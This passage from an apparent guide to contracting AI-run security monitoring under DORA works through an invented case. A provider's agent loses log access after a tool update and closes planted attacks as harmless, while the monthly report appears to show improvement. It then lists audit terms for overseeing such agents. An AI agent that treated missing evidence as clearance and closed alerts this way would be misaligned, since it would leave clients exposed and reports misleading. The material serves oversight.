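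Under DORA, the client still answers to the regulator for a failure, even if its contract makes the provider pay for it. The client should therefore make one of its own executives responsible for the decision to let the provider's agents close alerts. The provider should name someone responsible for how well the agents do it.

### A monthly report that hides a failure

The client in the earlier example pays £15,000 a month for monitoring. This is the invented report its provider sends for October:

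| Provider's report | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Alerts resolved automatically | 95% | 98% |
| Alerts sent to the provider's analysts | 600 | 240 |
| Median time to resolve an alert | 4 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Breaches confirmed | 0 | 0 |

The service seems to have improved. But the client had secretly planted 20 attacks each month, each raising one alert, and its auditor asks for some further figures:

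| Auditor's figures | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks closed as harmless | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Alerts closed after searches that found nothing | 300 | 2,100 |
| Days on which the agent could search the file server's logs | 30 of 30 | 8 of 31 |

On 9 October, the provider updated the agent's search tool, and the tool lost its connection to the file server's logs. Every search of those logs then came back empty. The agent took the empty results as signs that nothing had happened and closed more alerts, more quickly. The fault therefore caused the rise from 95% to 98%. All nine missed attacks came after the update.

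Nine errors among 11,760 automatic closures barely affect the provider's overall accuracy. The provider could also truthfully report no confirmed breaches, since an agent that can't see the file server is unlikely to confirm a breach there. The client wouldn't get a refund, because the contract guarantees a fast response and the provider responded faster than ever.

The planted attacks reveal the problem within a month. Twenty attacks are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but such a large difference between the two months would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That is reason enough to stop automatic closures and investigate.

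### What to demand from a provider

A buyer can ask for six terms, and an auditor can check each of them against evidence that the provider's summary doesn't contain:

| Contract term | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| A list of the decisions agents make without a person | A month of closed alerts, each marked with who or what closed it and why |
| A maximum miss rate on attacks the client plants | Results for each type of attack, from the client's own count |
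| Notice before any change of model, instructions or tools | A dated list of changes, with test results from before and after each one |
| Access to raw logs and to the agent's searches | A closed alert that the auditor can reconstruct without the provider's help |
| Prompt reports of incidents and of serious agent errors | The times at which the provider learned of past incidents and told the client |
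| A tested exit | A record of the last test, including what failed |

DORA already requires financial firms to obtain much of this. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 (EUR-Lex) requires contracts to include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Every technology contract must also oblige the provider to help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance. Organisations outside finance can copy these terms.

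A provider may regard a new model as an improvement and see no need to announce it, so the contract should explicitly require notice of model changes, say, 30 days ahead. The client can then plant attacks before and after the change. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the notice period, and the provider can report them the same day. The list of decisions should also match the limits the client has set on what agents may do without approval.

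The client should choose the planted attacks and their timing, and tell as few people at the provider as safety allows. Tying part of the fee to the results gives the provider a reason to look for attacks every month, which a penalty for rare breaches doesn't. The contract should not reward a high share of automatic closures.

Raw logs are most useful if the client keeps its own protected copy, which the auditor can use to review a random sample of closed alerts. Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. It makes sense to check most intensively then, but some checks have to continue for as long as the provider can change the agent.

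A four-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the client would leave a client under NIS2 most of its 24 hours to prepare the early warning. The deadline should run from when the provider has good reason to suspect a serious incident, so that a slow investigation can't postpone it. The provider should also report when its agent wrongly closed alerts at another client for a reason that could affect this one. It can do so without naming the other client.

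Article 28 requires financial firms to test their exit plans for critical services. A SOC can do this by running for a weekend without the provider, using its own staff or a second firm. The test should show whether alerts still reach someone, whether the client can read its old logs and whether the provider's accounts stop working once the client revokes them. It may also show that what the agent has learned about the client's normal activity is stored only on the provider's systems. The contract should let the client export this information in a form another provider can read.

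Small clients may lack the bargaining power to get all six terms. Several could share the cost of one auditor. DORA also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect the rights of other clients. A small client should prioritize planted attacks and its own copy of the logs, since it can arrange both largely by itself. Before signing, it should check that the contract doesn't forbid either.
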